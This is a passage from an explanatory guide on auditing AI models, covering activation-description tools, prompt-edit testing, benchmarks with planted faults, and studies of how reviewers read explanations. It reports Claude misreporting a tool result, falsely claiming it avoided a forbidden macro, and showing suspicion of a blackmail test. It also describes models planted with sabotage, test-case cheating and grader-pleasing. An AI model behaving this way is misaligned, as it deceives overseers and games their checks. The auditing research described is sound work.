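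The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code, such as one that stores information in the order of the paragraphs. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text. The researchers had begun by training both models on summaries written by another Claude model. In early experiments without this step, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

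### The ignored tool result

One of the paper's cases comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. A user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude gave the answer as 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

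The answer was right, but an auditor would still want to know why the model misreported the tool's result. It might have overlooked the result, trusted its own arithmetic, or set out to mislead the user. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the problem and later relied on that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive.

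The researchers checked part of this account with a different method, which estimates how strongly features from a sparse autoencoder affect an output. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model processed the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the feature for the tool's "92" did. This supports the claim that the model calculated the answer early. It gives less support to the claim that the model had no plan to deceive, which is based on where the descriptions did and didn't mention deception.

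Karvonen and colleagues question how much the autoencoder contributed to finding such causes. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models, without the explanation, and asked for their top five guesses. Both models put the right cause first in all ten attempts. The researchers repeated this for three other cases from the autoencoder paper, and for every model and case the right cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An auditor could therefore have got the same ideas with less work, but would still need evidence to tell which guess was right.

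### Reading around invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a specific source that was not in the text. The rate of such errors stayed roughly constant as the autoencoder trained, so longer training may not fix them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the descriptions with the texts and found that statements about the general theme, such as Korean historical records, were right more often than specific names or quotations. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also right more often. An auditor should therefore look for repeated themes, check every factual detail against the original text, and confirm important conclusions by another method.

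The reconstructor can help a little in distinguishing true statements from false ones. On average, deleting a true statement from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to test whether any one sentence was true.

These rules come from statements about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors are usually more interested in statements about what the model was doing, such as planning to deceive, and no one knows whether the same rules work for those. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activations don't contain.

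One way to test a statement about the model is to edit the statement and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The researchers gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description of the activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the activations, and applied that change to Claude. Claude then often ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". The edit worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd sentences, but the result is better evidence that Claude had planned the rhyme than the description alone.

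The method also requires a lot of computation. Training an autoencoder for a version of Gemma took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each token it describes, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors of long transcripts therefore have to choose which passages to examine, and may choose the wrong ones.

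### Editing the prompt and counting the results

The randomNum experiment needed no access to Gemma's activations. It came from CHIVE, an automated method that Karvonen and colleagues published in August 2026. CHIVE applies paired testing to text. It runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. A second language model, the investigator, reads the responses, picks out unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that defines it, such as whether a response gives the wrong range for randomNum.

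The investigator then proposes possible causes and tests them by editing the prompt. After each edit, CHIVE collects 30 new responses, and a third model answers the same yes-or-no question about each one. Fixing the question in advance prevents the investigator from changing the definition to fit its theory. Finally, a language model acting as judge assesses whether the experiments support the explanation.

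Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the original program and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b". When the investigator removed the rest of the program, Gemma still got the range wrong 93% of the time, so the surrounding code didn't cause the mistake. The error rate fell to 43% when the investigator explicitly asked for bugs, which suggests that the main cause wasn't Gemma noticing the problem and politely leaving it out. Adding a comment that explained what the two inputs did lowered the error rate only to 73%.

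An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 in fees for the investigator and judge, plus the cost of running the model under study. An auditor of the lender's chatbot could use the same approach by changing only the address in an applicant's file and comparing 30 responses to each version.

Thirty responses are enough to detect only large effects. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count an edit as effective only if it changes the rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective if the change is 15 points or less. To detect a five-point gap between ethnic groups, an auditor would need well over a thousand responses for each version, preferably spread over many applications.

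Each edit must also change only one thing. Changing an address from a poor area to a rich one might make an applicant's income look implausible, and the chatbot might react to that instead. CHIVE uses another language model to flag edits that change several things at once, but that model can miss subtle side effects. Even a well-controlled experiment explains behaviour only in terms of the prompt. It can show that the names "max" and "min" cause the mistake, but not how Gemma processes them or which training data led it to associate them with a range.

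Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits, which anyone with access to the same model can reproduce. They don't treat the investigator's explanations as established, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An auditor should do the same and report the edits and counts alongside any explanation.

### How much the tools help auditors

One convincing case doesn't show that a tool helps auditors in general, so researchers measure the tool's uplift, which is how much it improves an auditor's success. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 language models for this purpose. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the models rarely disclose their behaviour when asked.

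The auditor was an automated agent, a language model that can use tools. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, so the success rates are higher than they would be if the agent had made only one guess per run.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used only the model's outputs. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, the audited model continued them as plain text outside its usual chat format, and the agent read the results. The same technique brought no improvement when the agent had to write the openings itself, and the agent never tried it in two thirds of the runs.

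The researchers had made the models in several ways, and tools that read or changed activations helped on some types and hurt on others. On one type, these tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. On models made more resistant to questioning, they lowered success by an average of almost four percentage points. Even on the type where they helped most, the best output-only tools did better.

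A tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. This happened partly because agents neglected tools or used them badly, and partly because tools distracted them. For example, a technique meant to make the audited models more honest led those models to report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. The agent succeeded only 22.3% of the time with this technique.

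The agent also failed to work out what the evidence meant. When one model couldn't solve a programming problem, it cheated by writing code that handled only the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for this kind of cheating.

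Treutlein and colleagues found a similar gap in their search for saboteurs, which relied on the models' outputs. An automated agent generated and scored thousands of test conversations. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always noted the sabotage, but its overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because many milder problems obscured the evidence against the other two. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all three within two hours without misidentifying either of the harmless models. The saboteurs made no effort to hide, so auditors can infer little from this result about models that do. It is still a good reason for auditors to read the highest-scoring conversations themselves.

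Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder on another planted fault. The model secretly tried to please the automated grader used in its training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that graders liked this. An agent with the autoencoder found the hidden motive more often than agents without it, and could do so without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help agents find it.

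The autoencoder helped the agent connect odd habits to a single motive, but didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found. It was no help when the agent could search the specific training documents that described the graders' supposed preferences, because a simple search found those preferences almost immediately. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them.

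### Why CHIVE found no benefit

Karvonen and colleagues tested internal tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave a language model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Some versions of this predictor could also use a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

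| Evidence available | GPT-5.5 as predictor | Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. Claude did no better when allowed more tool uses or more tokens per use.

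These findings are compatible with the improvement on planted faults, because planted behaviours often leave traces in the model's activations that the user's request doesn't explain. For example, if a user asks for an omelette recipe and a description of the activations mentions biases in automated graders, the auditor has an obvious lead.

With randomNum, the cause is already in the prompt. Descriptions of Gemma's activations might mention the names "max" and "min" and a range of numbers, but the auditor can see all of these in the transcript. The auditor needs to know whether the names cause the mistake, and the tools almost never supplied that information. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only three of the 479 claims in which the edit changed the behaviour.

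Sometimes the descriptions suggested the wrong cause. A user asked what goals streamers on Twitch set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from an example setting elsewhere in the prompt. Changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor that used them wrongly inferred that Gemma had chosen a well-known name. The predictor without the autoencoder identified the setting and answered correctly.

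The tasks also differed. The agents looking for planted faults started without knowing what was wrong, so a tool could help by suggesting where to look. CHIVE's predictors already had a proposed cause and only had to judge whether it was real. A tool that is good at suggesting causes may not be good at choosing between them.

The results in *AuditBench* lie in between. The researchers planted the behaviours, which may therefore have left unusual traces, but how easily a tool could find them depended on how the researchers had made the model. *AuditBench* tested sparse autoencoders but not the natural language autoencoder. The sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, as in the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

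It isn't clear which setting is closer to a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that emerge gradually from ordinary training, which makes success on planted faults weaker evidence. CHIVE studies naturally occurring behaviour, but only where editing the prompt can establish the cause, and an auditor who can edit the prompt doesn't need an internal tool to predict the result. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if a tool fails when its output can be checked, that is a reason to doubt it in cases where checking isn't possible.

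### Questions that editing the prompt can't settle

Internal tools are most useful for questions about something the model doesn't write down. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, the researchers examined a task that the model had been told to complete without macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it hadn't. Anyone who read the program could see that the line was false. The descriptions of the activations also suggested that the model meant the line to mislead whoever graded the task, although its written output contained no such reasoning.

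A similar problem arises when a model suspects that it is being tested. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, it might behave worse in ordinary use.

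Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed when it should. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing suspicion if the description of any token mentioned a test. Two ordinary coding sessions (4%) met this criterion, and both were about designing tests. On 10 of the 16 tests they examined, more than 5% of responses met it. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing.

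The researchers also rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. The measured suspicion fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some differences were small enough to be due to chance. Asking the model whether it had suspected a test would be simpler, but the question might prompt it to notice clues it had missed, and a deceptive model could lie.

The measure is too crude to estimate how often a model suspects a test. In the blackmail test, it detected less suspicion than the model expressed in writing, probably because 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. The rule of counting a response when any one of the 50 mentions a test is also arbitrary, and a different number of tokens would give a different rate. An auditor could still use the results to report that signs of suspicion were more common in a safety test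 than in ordinary use.

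## How reviewers read explanations

An accurate explanation doesn't help an audit if reviewers draw the wrong conclusion from it. Researchers have tested how people read explanations by showing them a model's decisions with different amounts or kinds of explanation. The main danger in these experiments is over-trust, or relying on a model more than its performance justifies.

### Accurate details about a discriminatory model

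In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. They recruited 83 people online, showed each of them eight candidates with the model's predictions, and asked whether each candidate would pass.

The first group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. The second group also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The third group saw all of this, plus the real exam results of three similar candidates and charts comparing the candidate with others. All the information was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

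The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups, and was more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned problems with race or gender, and fewer did so in the groups that had more information. Nobody fully worked out how the model made its predictions.

The model's accuracy of 93.7% is lower than it would be if the model passed everyone, though it may sound impressive to someone who doesn't know the pass rate. Out of every 1,000 candidates in the data, 948 passed the exam and 52 failed, so a model that passed everyone would make 52 mistakes and be 94.8% accurate. The discriminatory model made 63 mistakes per 1,000. By failing all Black men, it correctly predicted some failures but wrongly failed a larger number of men who had passed.

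Overall accuracy also doesn't show which groups the errors affect. Among candidates who actually passed, the model wrongly failed all the Black men and nobody else. Comparing this error rate across groups would have been enough to expose the discrimination.

The experiment was small, and its evidence on perceived fairness is weaker than its evidence on agreement, because only one of the four fairness ratings, the one about race, differed significantly between groups. The researchers also deliberately left out measures of how much each input mattered, which would have revealed the problem. So the study is good evidence that irrelevant detail can mislead people, but it doesn't show that relevant explanations would.

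### Missing a proxy

An explanation can include the input responsible for a bias without the reader recognising the bias. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this with loans in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They trained models that were biased either directly against women or against people who had attended women's colleges. Participants judged whether ten applicants would repay on time. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw a chart of how much each input had contributed.

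The charts helped people notice the direct bias, but not the bias that worked through the college. In both cases, the charts made people more likely to accept the model's biased predictions, even when they had noticed the unfairness.

The researchers then told participants that the model favoured one group by more than a common fairness standard allows, and told some participants how strongly each college was associated with women. People became better at recognising the indirect bias when they had both facts, or fewer facts and a chart. They also predicted on-time repayment more often for the disadvantaged group, which made their own decisions fairer.

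Our lender's postcode index works like the college. A reviewer who reads that the index took 45 points off an applicant's score may think this is a reasonable judgement about credit risk. The auditor needs to show the ethnic make-up of the neighbourhoods next to the chart, or the reviewer may never connect the index with ethnicity.

### Explanations that make bias visible

The design of a chart can affect what people notice even when the model stays the same. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) surveyed 818 people, mostly non-experts, about a loan model that favoured men. Each person saw seven scenarios, including a man and a woman who differed only in sex but got different decisions.

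People understood the model better when a chart gave the size and direction of each input's effect, as SHAP and LIME charts do. They understood it less well with anchors and with graphs from which they had to work out the effects themselves. When the researchers added explicit values to those graphs, people understood the model better, perceived more bias and trusted the model less.

In another experiment, the researchers showed people the same kind of chart for the biased model and for one trained to be fairer. People perceived less bias in the fairer model and trusted it more, so the chart helped them tell the two apart. The difference in trust was modest, at 0.44 standard deviations.

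The researchers also made the bias less noticeable by adding extra graphs that appeared when people moved the mouse over an input. Compared with a simplified chart of the same biased model, this version led people to perceive less bias and trust the model more, although they understood it almost equally well. A lender could therefore reassure a reviewer without including anything false.

### The parole study

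An explanation can also report bias directly. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 American non-experts decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. They did this alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with both recommendations and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias, in varying order. The chart showed how large the bias was, which group it harmed, and which inputs contributed to it.

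The study measured how much each person's accuracy differed between decisions about Black and white candidates. The average gap fell from 26.6 percentage points to 11.1. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%, and people found the system with charts harder to use.

The fall is less impressive than it looks because people made more decisions in the conditions with more help, and chance produces smaller gaps when people make more decisions. The study measured the size of each person's gap but not its direction, so chance gaps in opposite directions couldn't cancel out. Someone who is equally good at judging both groups, but judges only four people from each, will often be right about three in one group and two in the other, which counts as a 25-point gap. The last row of the table gives the average gap that chance alone would produce if everyone were right 60% of the time about both groups.

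| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Measured gap (percentage points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from chance | about 27 | about 19 | about 14 |

Chance could therefore account for most of the improvement. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the different numbers of decisions didn't matter, but the measured gaps follow the chance figures closely. Repeating the study with equal numbers of decisions would settle the question.

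The study also can't show that the charts helped people judge an AI, because it didn't use a real one. The researchers generated the bias figures at random and made half the recommendations correct. At most, the results suggest that a warning about bias makes people decide more carefully.

### Ranking models by bias

People did better when they only had to compare two numbers. Nguyen, Michels and colleagues (2024), in *NOMATTERXAI*, studied models that detect toxic comments. They swapped gendered words, such as "he" for "she", in 500 comments and calculated how often each model's decision stayed the same. They then gave online workers this percentage for two models, in one sentence each, and asked which model was less biased.

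The researchers compared three models in pairs, and people chose correctly more often than chance for all three pairs. The study recruited 149 people and kept 120, excluding those who answered too quickly or failed a question about what bias means. The results are therefore little evidence about readers who don't understand the term. The study also had no group that received a different kind of explanation.

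The sentence summarizes paired tests, which need no explanation method. The study supports giving reviewers the results of such tests in plain language, but it doesn't show that feature attributions would have helped them.

### Highlighted words

Early evidence in favour of explanations came from a different task, labelling film reviews as positive or negative. In *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, Schmidt and Biessmann (2019) gave this task to online workers. Some workers saw three highlighted words that had mattered to a model's prediction, but none saw the prediction. With the better of two highlighting methods, workers' accuracy rose from 78.0% to 84.5%, and their average time per review fell from 8.9 to 6.7 seconds. A similar test with book categories produced a smaller improvement.

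The paper calls these workers auditors, but they were judging reviews, not the model. The highlights helped because the model was about 87% accurate, which was better than the workers did without help. People who follow a discriminatory model's hints in the same way will repeat its discrimination.

The paper also measured over-trust, by dividing how closely workers' labels matched the model's predictions by how closely they matched the true labels:

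trust coefficient = information shared with the model's predictions per second ÷ information shared with the true labels per second

A coefficient above 1 means workers followed the model more closely than the truth. For film reviews, it was 0.71 without highlights and 1.22 with the method that improved accuracy most. Those highlights made workers both more accurate and more likely to copy the model's mistakes.

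In a more recent study, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge the model itself. They used 48 comments that two language models had correctly classified as toxic or harmless. Annotators, apparently six, read each comment and made their own prediction. The annotators then saw explanations that scored the words by importance, and rated how much the model seemed to rely on racial bias. The researchers compared these ratings with how much the model's confidence changed when they replaced the racial group in the comment with another.

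| Explanation method | Correlation with measured bias | How easy annotators found it to interpret (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each word, ignoring the direction of its effect | 0.43 | 2.92 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| Removing each word, showing the direction | 0.34 | 2.78 |
| KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP | 0.25 | 2.52 |
| Input times gradient, showing only the size of the effect | 0.12 | 3.18 |
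| Input times gradient, averaged | −0.08 | 2.44 |

The explanations that people found easiest to interpret were among the least useful for detecting bias. An auditor therefore shouldn't choose a method just because reviewers like it. With only 48 comments, each correlation has a margin of error of almost 0.3, so the exact ranking isn't reliable. The study also had no group without explanations, so it's unclear how well annotators would have guessed from the comments alone.

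### Do professionals do better?

Most people in these experiments were online workers with no training in auditing. Professional auditors might know to ask what accuracy a trivial model would achieve, and they would have more time and stronger reasons to be careful. But even the data scientists surveyed by Krishna and colleagues often used arbitrary rules to resolve conflicts between explanations, and Correll and colleagues cite research in which self-described AI experts misread explanation tools.

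The closest evidence on professional reviewers comes from hiring. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a dashboard with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard covered a system that suggests vacancies, and the researchers had planted biases in artificial data. The dashboard showed four measures of fairness for different groups, combined them into a score, and listed the groups that fared worst.

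When the researchers asked people to choose a trait and name the most disadvantaged group, 42 of the 70 answered correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, mostly by naming a trait such as gender instead of a group such as women. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers. Only the time people spent on the task significantly predicted success.

People could find the worst group without understanding the fairness measures, because the dashboard made it easy to spot. The median score on a test of understanding was only 43%. People who were familiar with fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard better, but their familiarity wasn't clearly related to their test scores. An auditor therefore can't treat reviewers' confidence as evidence that they understand, even when the reviewers have relevant experience.

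The employees weren't auditors, and they used the dashboard for only about 17 minutes with nothing at stake. An experiment with working auditors, real case files and several days to investigate would be much more informative.

### What separates the results

The experiments measured different things, so nobody can rank them on a single scale. The table compares what readers saw with what happened.

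| Experiment | Did readers see the bias itself? | Did they have a baseline? | Single cases or a pattern? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correll and colleagues | No | No | Single cases | More detail increased agreement with a discriminatory model |
| Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, charts only | Only when gender was an input | No | Single cases | People noticed direct bias and missed the proxy |
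| Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, with both facts | Yes | A fairness standard | Both | People recognised the proxy and decided more fairly |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Yes, through the effect of sex | A matched man and woman | Mostly single cases | Clearer charts made people perceive more bias |
| Daish and colleagues | Yes, but the figures were invented | Zero bias | Both | Gaps shrank, perhaps by chance |
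| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | A second model | Pattern | People ranked models better than chance |
| Wang and colleagues | Indirectly, through important words | No | Single cases | Usefulness varied greatly between methods |
| Verheyden and colleagues | Yes | Other groups | Pattern | 42 of 70 people named the right group |

The clearest difference was that readers were good at noticing bias when the explanation showed a measurement of it, but poor at inferring it from other information. This limits what explanations add to plain testing, because the most helpful ones mostly reported test results.

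A baseline seems to help because most numbers are hard to interpret alone. A reader can't tell whether 93.7% accuracy is good without knowing the pass rate, or whether a 45-point deduction is unusual without seeing other applicants' deductions. But the experiments that supplied a baseline usually also showed the bias, so their results don't isolate the baseline's effect.

Patterns matter because discrimination is often invisible in a single decision, but even one matched pair gives the reader something to question. In *WeAudit* (2025), members of the public looked for harmful outputs from image generators, and 74% of their 164 reports compared outputs from different prompts. The tool encouraged such comparisons, so the figure doesn't prove that they work better, but comparing outputs often revealed harms that people had previously missed.

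### Presenting explanations to reviewers

Before showing reviewers an explanation, the auditor should ask them to write down what they would expect to see if the suspicion were true and what would count against it. For our lender, they might write that a biased model would deduct more points in areas where one ethnic group lives, and that similar deductions everywhere would be evidence against bias. This makes it harder for them to accept a plausible story about debt and forget the original question. None of these experiments tested this rule directly. It could also make reviewers look only for what they expect, so they should record anything surprising too.

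The auditor should then show the explanation next to a baseline and leave out details irrelevant to the question. A reviewer could see the applicant's 45-point deduction for postcode, the average deduction for each ethnic group, and the decision for an otherwise identical applicant with an average postcode index. If the lender advertises its model's accuracy, the auditor should add the accuracy of approving everyone.

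Verheyden and colleagues recommend using short questions to check whether reviewers have understood an explanation. The auditor might ask whether the applicant's score would rise, fall or stay the same with an average index, and then run the model to check the answer. Reviewers who get this wrong need help before they judge anything harder.

The best check is to test reviewers on models with planted faults, as researchers already do with explanation methods and automated auditors. The auditor could prepare six copies of the lender's model, add a postcode penalty to three of them, and ask reviewers to find those three. Someone who guessed would find all three one time in 20. The unaltered copies are essential, because a reviewer who called every model biased would otherwise get a perfect score. In the experiments by Kaufman and colleagues, some people considered even the fairer model discriminatory,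 simply because its inputs included sex and age.

To test whether the explanations help, the auditor can give them to half the reviewers and give the other half only paired-test results. A small team can detect only a large benefit. If nine of ten reviewers succeeded with explanations and five of ten without, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance about one time in seven. If the reviewers with explanations miss the planted penalty, the auditor can simplify the charts and try again with a different fault, so that nobody recognises it from the first test.

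## Turning findings into repairs and a report

Developers can test an explanation by changing the model, which most auditors can't do. If an explanation traces a fault to part of the training data, developers can correct that data, retrain the model and see whether the fault disappears.

### Why Claude answered in Russian

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language even though the prompt was entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with their natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in words.

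In one conversation, the prompt included the word "vodka" and Claude replied in Russian. The word doesn't seem to have caused this. The descriptions of Claude's activations mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

The researchers then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and searched the descriptions for language names. The language Claude eventually used appeared well before its reply, while other foreign languages hardly appeared at all. The autoencoder's descriptions often contain made-up details, but if they had mentioned languages at random, the wrong ones would have turned up too.

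Claude seemed to have inferred from flimsy evidence that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the response left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's first language from slight traces in the English. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

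Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought to ask a more targeted tool whether Claude took the user to be Russian. Even if they had, the tool might have guessed yes. But the autoencoder may not have been the only way to reach this hypothesis, since Karvonen and colleagues found that older Claude models could often guess the cause of odd behaviour from a description of it.

### From symptom to retest

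The table divides the investigation into steps and shows how our lender might follow the same sequence.

| Step | Claude Opus 4.6 | The lender |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Claude answers English prompts in other languages | The model rejects many applicants with decent incomes from certain neighbourhoods |
| Hypothesis | Faulty training pairs taught Claude to look for a foreign speaker | SHAP values suggest that the postcode index is responsible |
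| Independent check | Claude still answers in Russian without the word "vodka" | Applications that differ only in postcode get different decisions |
| Cause in the data | Researchers find English prompts paired with foreign responses | The broker's index still counts defaults from ten years ago |
| Repair | Not reported | The broker recalculates the index and the lender retrains the model |
| Retest | Not reported | The lender repeats the paired tests and compares rejection rates |

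The paper documents the first four steps. Finding the faulty pairs is good evidence for the hypothesis because the researchers had described them beforehand, but it doesn't prove that the pairs caused the behaviour. The check with "champagne" rules out only that word as the trigger, not any other cue in the prompt.

Developers could test whether the faulty pairs caused the foreign-language replies by repairing them and retraining. They could train two copies of the model from the same starting point, one on the corrected pairs and one on the original data, and count how often each replies in another language to the same English prompts. They would need the uncorrected copy because the fault appeared in early versions and might have faded with further training anyway.

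Training the model to answer those particular prompts in English would be a weaker repair, because Claude might still make assumptions about users' nationality that affect its advice instead of its language.

The retest should measure the original symptom. Suppose the lender rejects 40% of applicants from one ethnic group and 30% from another, so it retrains its model without the postcode index. SHAP now assigns nothing to postcode, because the model no longer uses it. But if the rejection rates are now 38% and 30%, the repair has removed only a fifth of the gap. The rest might come from income figures that miss informal earnings, or from other inputs that reveal where people live. The developers would have to return to the second step.

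They should also check for new faults, like the gap between parents and other applicants that grew when Amsterdam corrected its welfare model.

### What an outside auditor needs from the provider

An outside auditor who could query those early versions of Claude might have counted the foreign-language replies and tried the prompt with "champagne", but couldn't have searched or corrected the training data. The audit report would have established that the fault existed, and the engineers would still have had to find the cause.

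With more access, an outside auditor can find the cause of a problem and plan a remedy. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an insurer whose customers complain about high premiums in some parts of town. An auditor confirms the pattern with test applications. The insurer has also given the auditor access to its systems and development practices, so the auditor can trace the pattern to old data from a time when those areas had more young drivers and therefore more reported accidents. The auditor plans a remedy, and later audits check that the insurer has followed it.

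This hypothetical auditor has two jobs that conflict, because someone who designs a repair will later have to judge their own work. It would be safer for the provider to design the repair and the auditor to test it. For that, the provider has to supply several things:

- **A way to search the training data.** If the data is private, the provider's staff can run the auditor's searches and return the matches. For Claude, the auditor could have asked for every English prompt with a response in another language.
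- **The history of the data.** If a faulty translation program produced the bad pairs, it will produce more of them unless someone fixes it.
- **Both versions of the model.** The auditor needs to run the same test on the faulty version and the repaired one.
- **A written reply to each finding.** It should name the person responsible and state what they changed, in which version, or why they changed nothing.

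### Internal auditors

Internal auditors can often get this material without negotiating for it. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma, Aydin and colleagues (2025) write that internal auditors can both advise managers on how to control AI systems and independently check whether the controls work. The authors work at Protiviti, a consultancy, and acknowledge that the AI Act doesn't require companies to involve internal auditors.

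They recommend that an internal auditor first check whether the system has any way to explain individual decisions. If it has none, the auditor should record a design deficiency, which may be serious enough to block the system. If the system is already in use, the auditor may also have to add an explanation method such as SHAP to find out how it behaves, probably with help from outside experts.

Many companies have risk managers who challenge the people building a model, and internal auditors who check the work of both. An internal auditor who supplies the missing explanations is also doing the risk managers' job, which can blur responsibilities. Damen and colleagues accept this mainly for companies that have nobody else to do that job.

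Calling a missing explanation method a deficiency arguably goes further than the AI Act, but it is a sensible rule for a credit model, because rejected applicants may have a legal right to an explanation. Our lender could satisfy the rule without SHAP, since the points in its additive model already explain each score.

Damen and colleagues also warn that explanations alone don't make a system compliant. Staff need the authority and skill to override the system. Auditors can use logs of decisions, interventions and model updates to check whether the controls worked over a whole period. Damen and colleagues suggest following ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard that external auditors also use, for the final report.

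Diakopoulos argues that an internal audit's value for accountability depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it. If the lender's internal auditors reported to the head of lending, that person could shelve an awkward finding. Reporting to the board instead would let the auditors keep the finding open until the repaired model passed its retest.

### What the report must contain

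Most readers of an audit report can't repeat the audit, so they need enough detail to judge it. According to Diakopoulos, auditors in a strong audit make clear which questions they asked, which thresholds they used, and how their data was limited. If the audited company can't fault the method, it has less basis for disputing what the result means.

| Item | Entry in the lender's report |
|---|---|
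| Claim tested | The postcode index decides more rejections in one ethnic group than in the other |
| Standard, set in advance | The lender fails if the difference exceeds five percentage points |
| Access granted | The archived spring version, its logs, and past applications with each applicant's ethnic group |
| Access refused | The broker's method, and an interview with the data scientist who added the index |
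| Model version | Spring version, with the index edition in use at the time; the reruns reproduced the logged scores |
| Explanation method and settings | Interventional SHAP, calculated exactly, with all past applicants as the comparison group |
| Checks passed | Postcode also ranked first when the auditor used approved applicants as the comparison group |
| Alternatives not excluded | The index may reflect real differences in repayment |

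The report should list refused access because readers can't otherwise tell whether the auditor looked for something and didn't find it or never had the chance to look. The last row gives the innocent explanations that remain possible. The lender will probably raise them anyway, and the report is more convincing if the auditor raises them first.

### Two versions of one finding

An auditor could write up the same results badly:

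> SHAP analysis proves that the lender's model discriminates by ethnicity. The postcode index causes the model to reject applicants from group A. Removing the index will make the model fair.

A better version would be:

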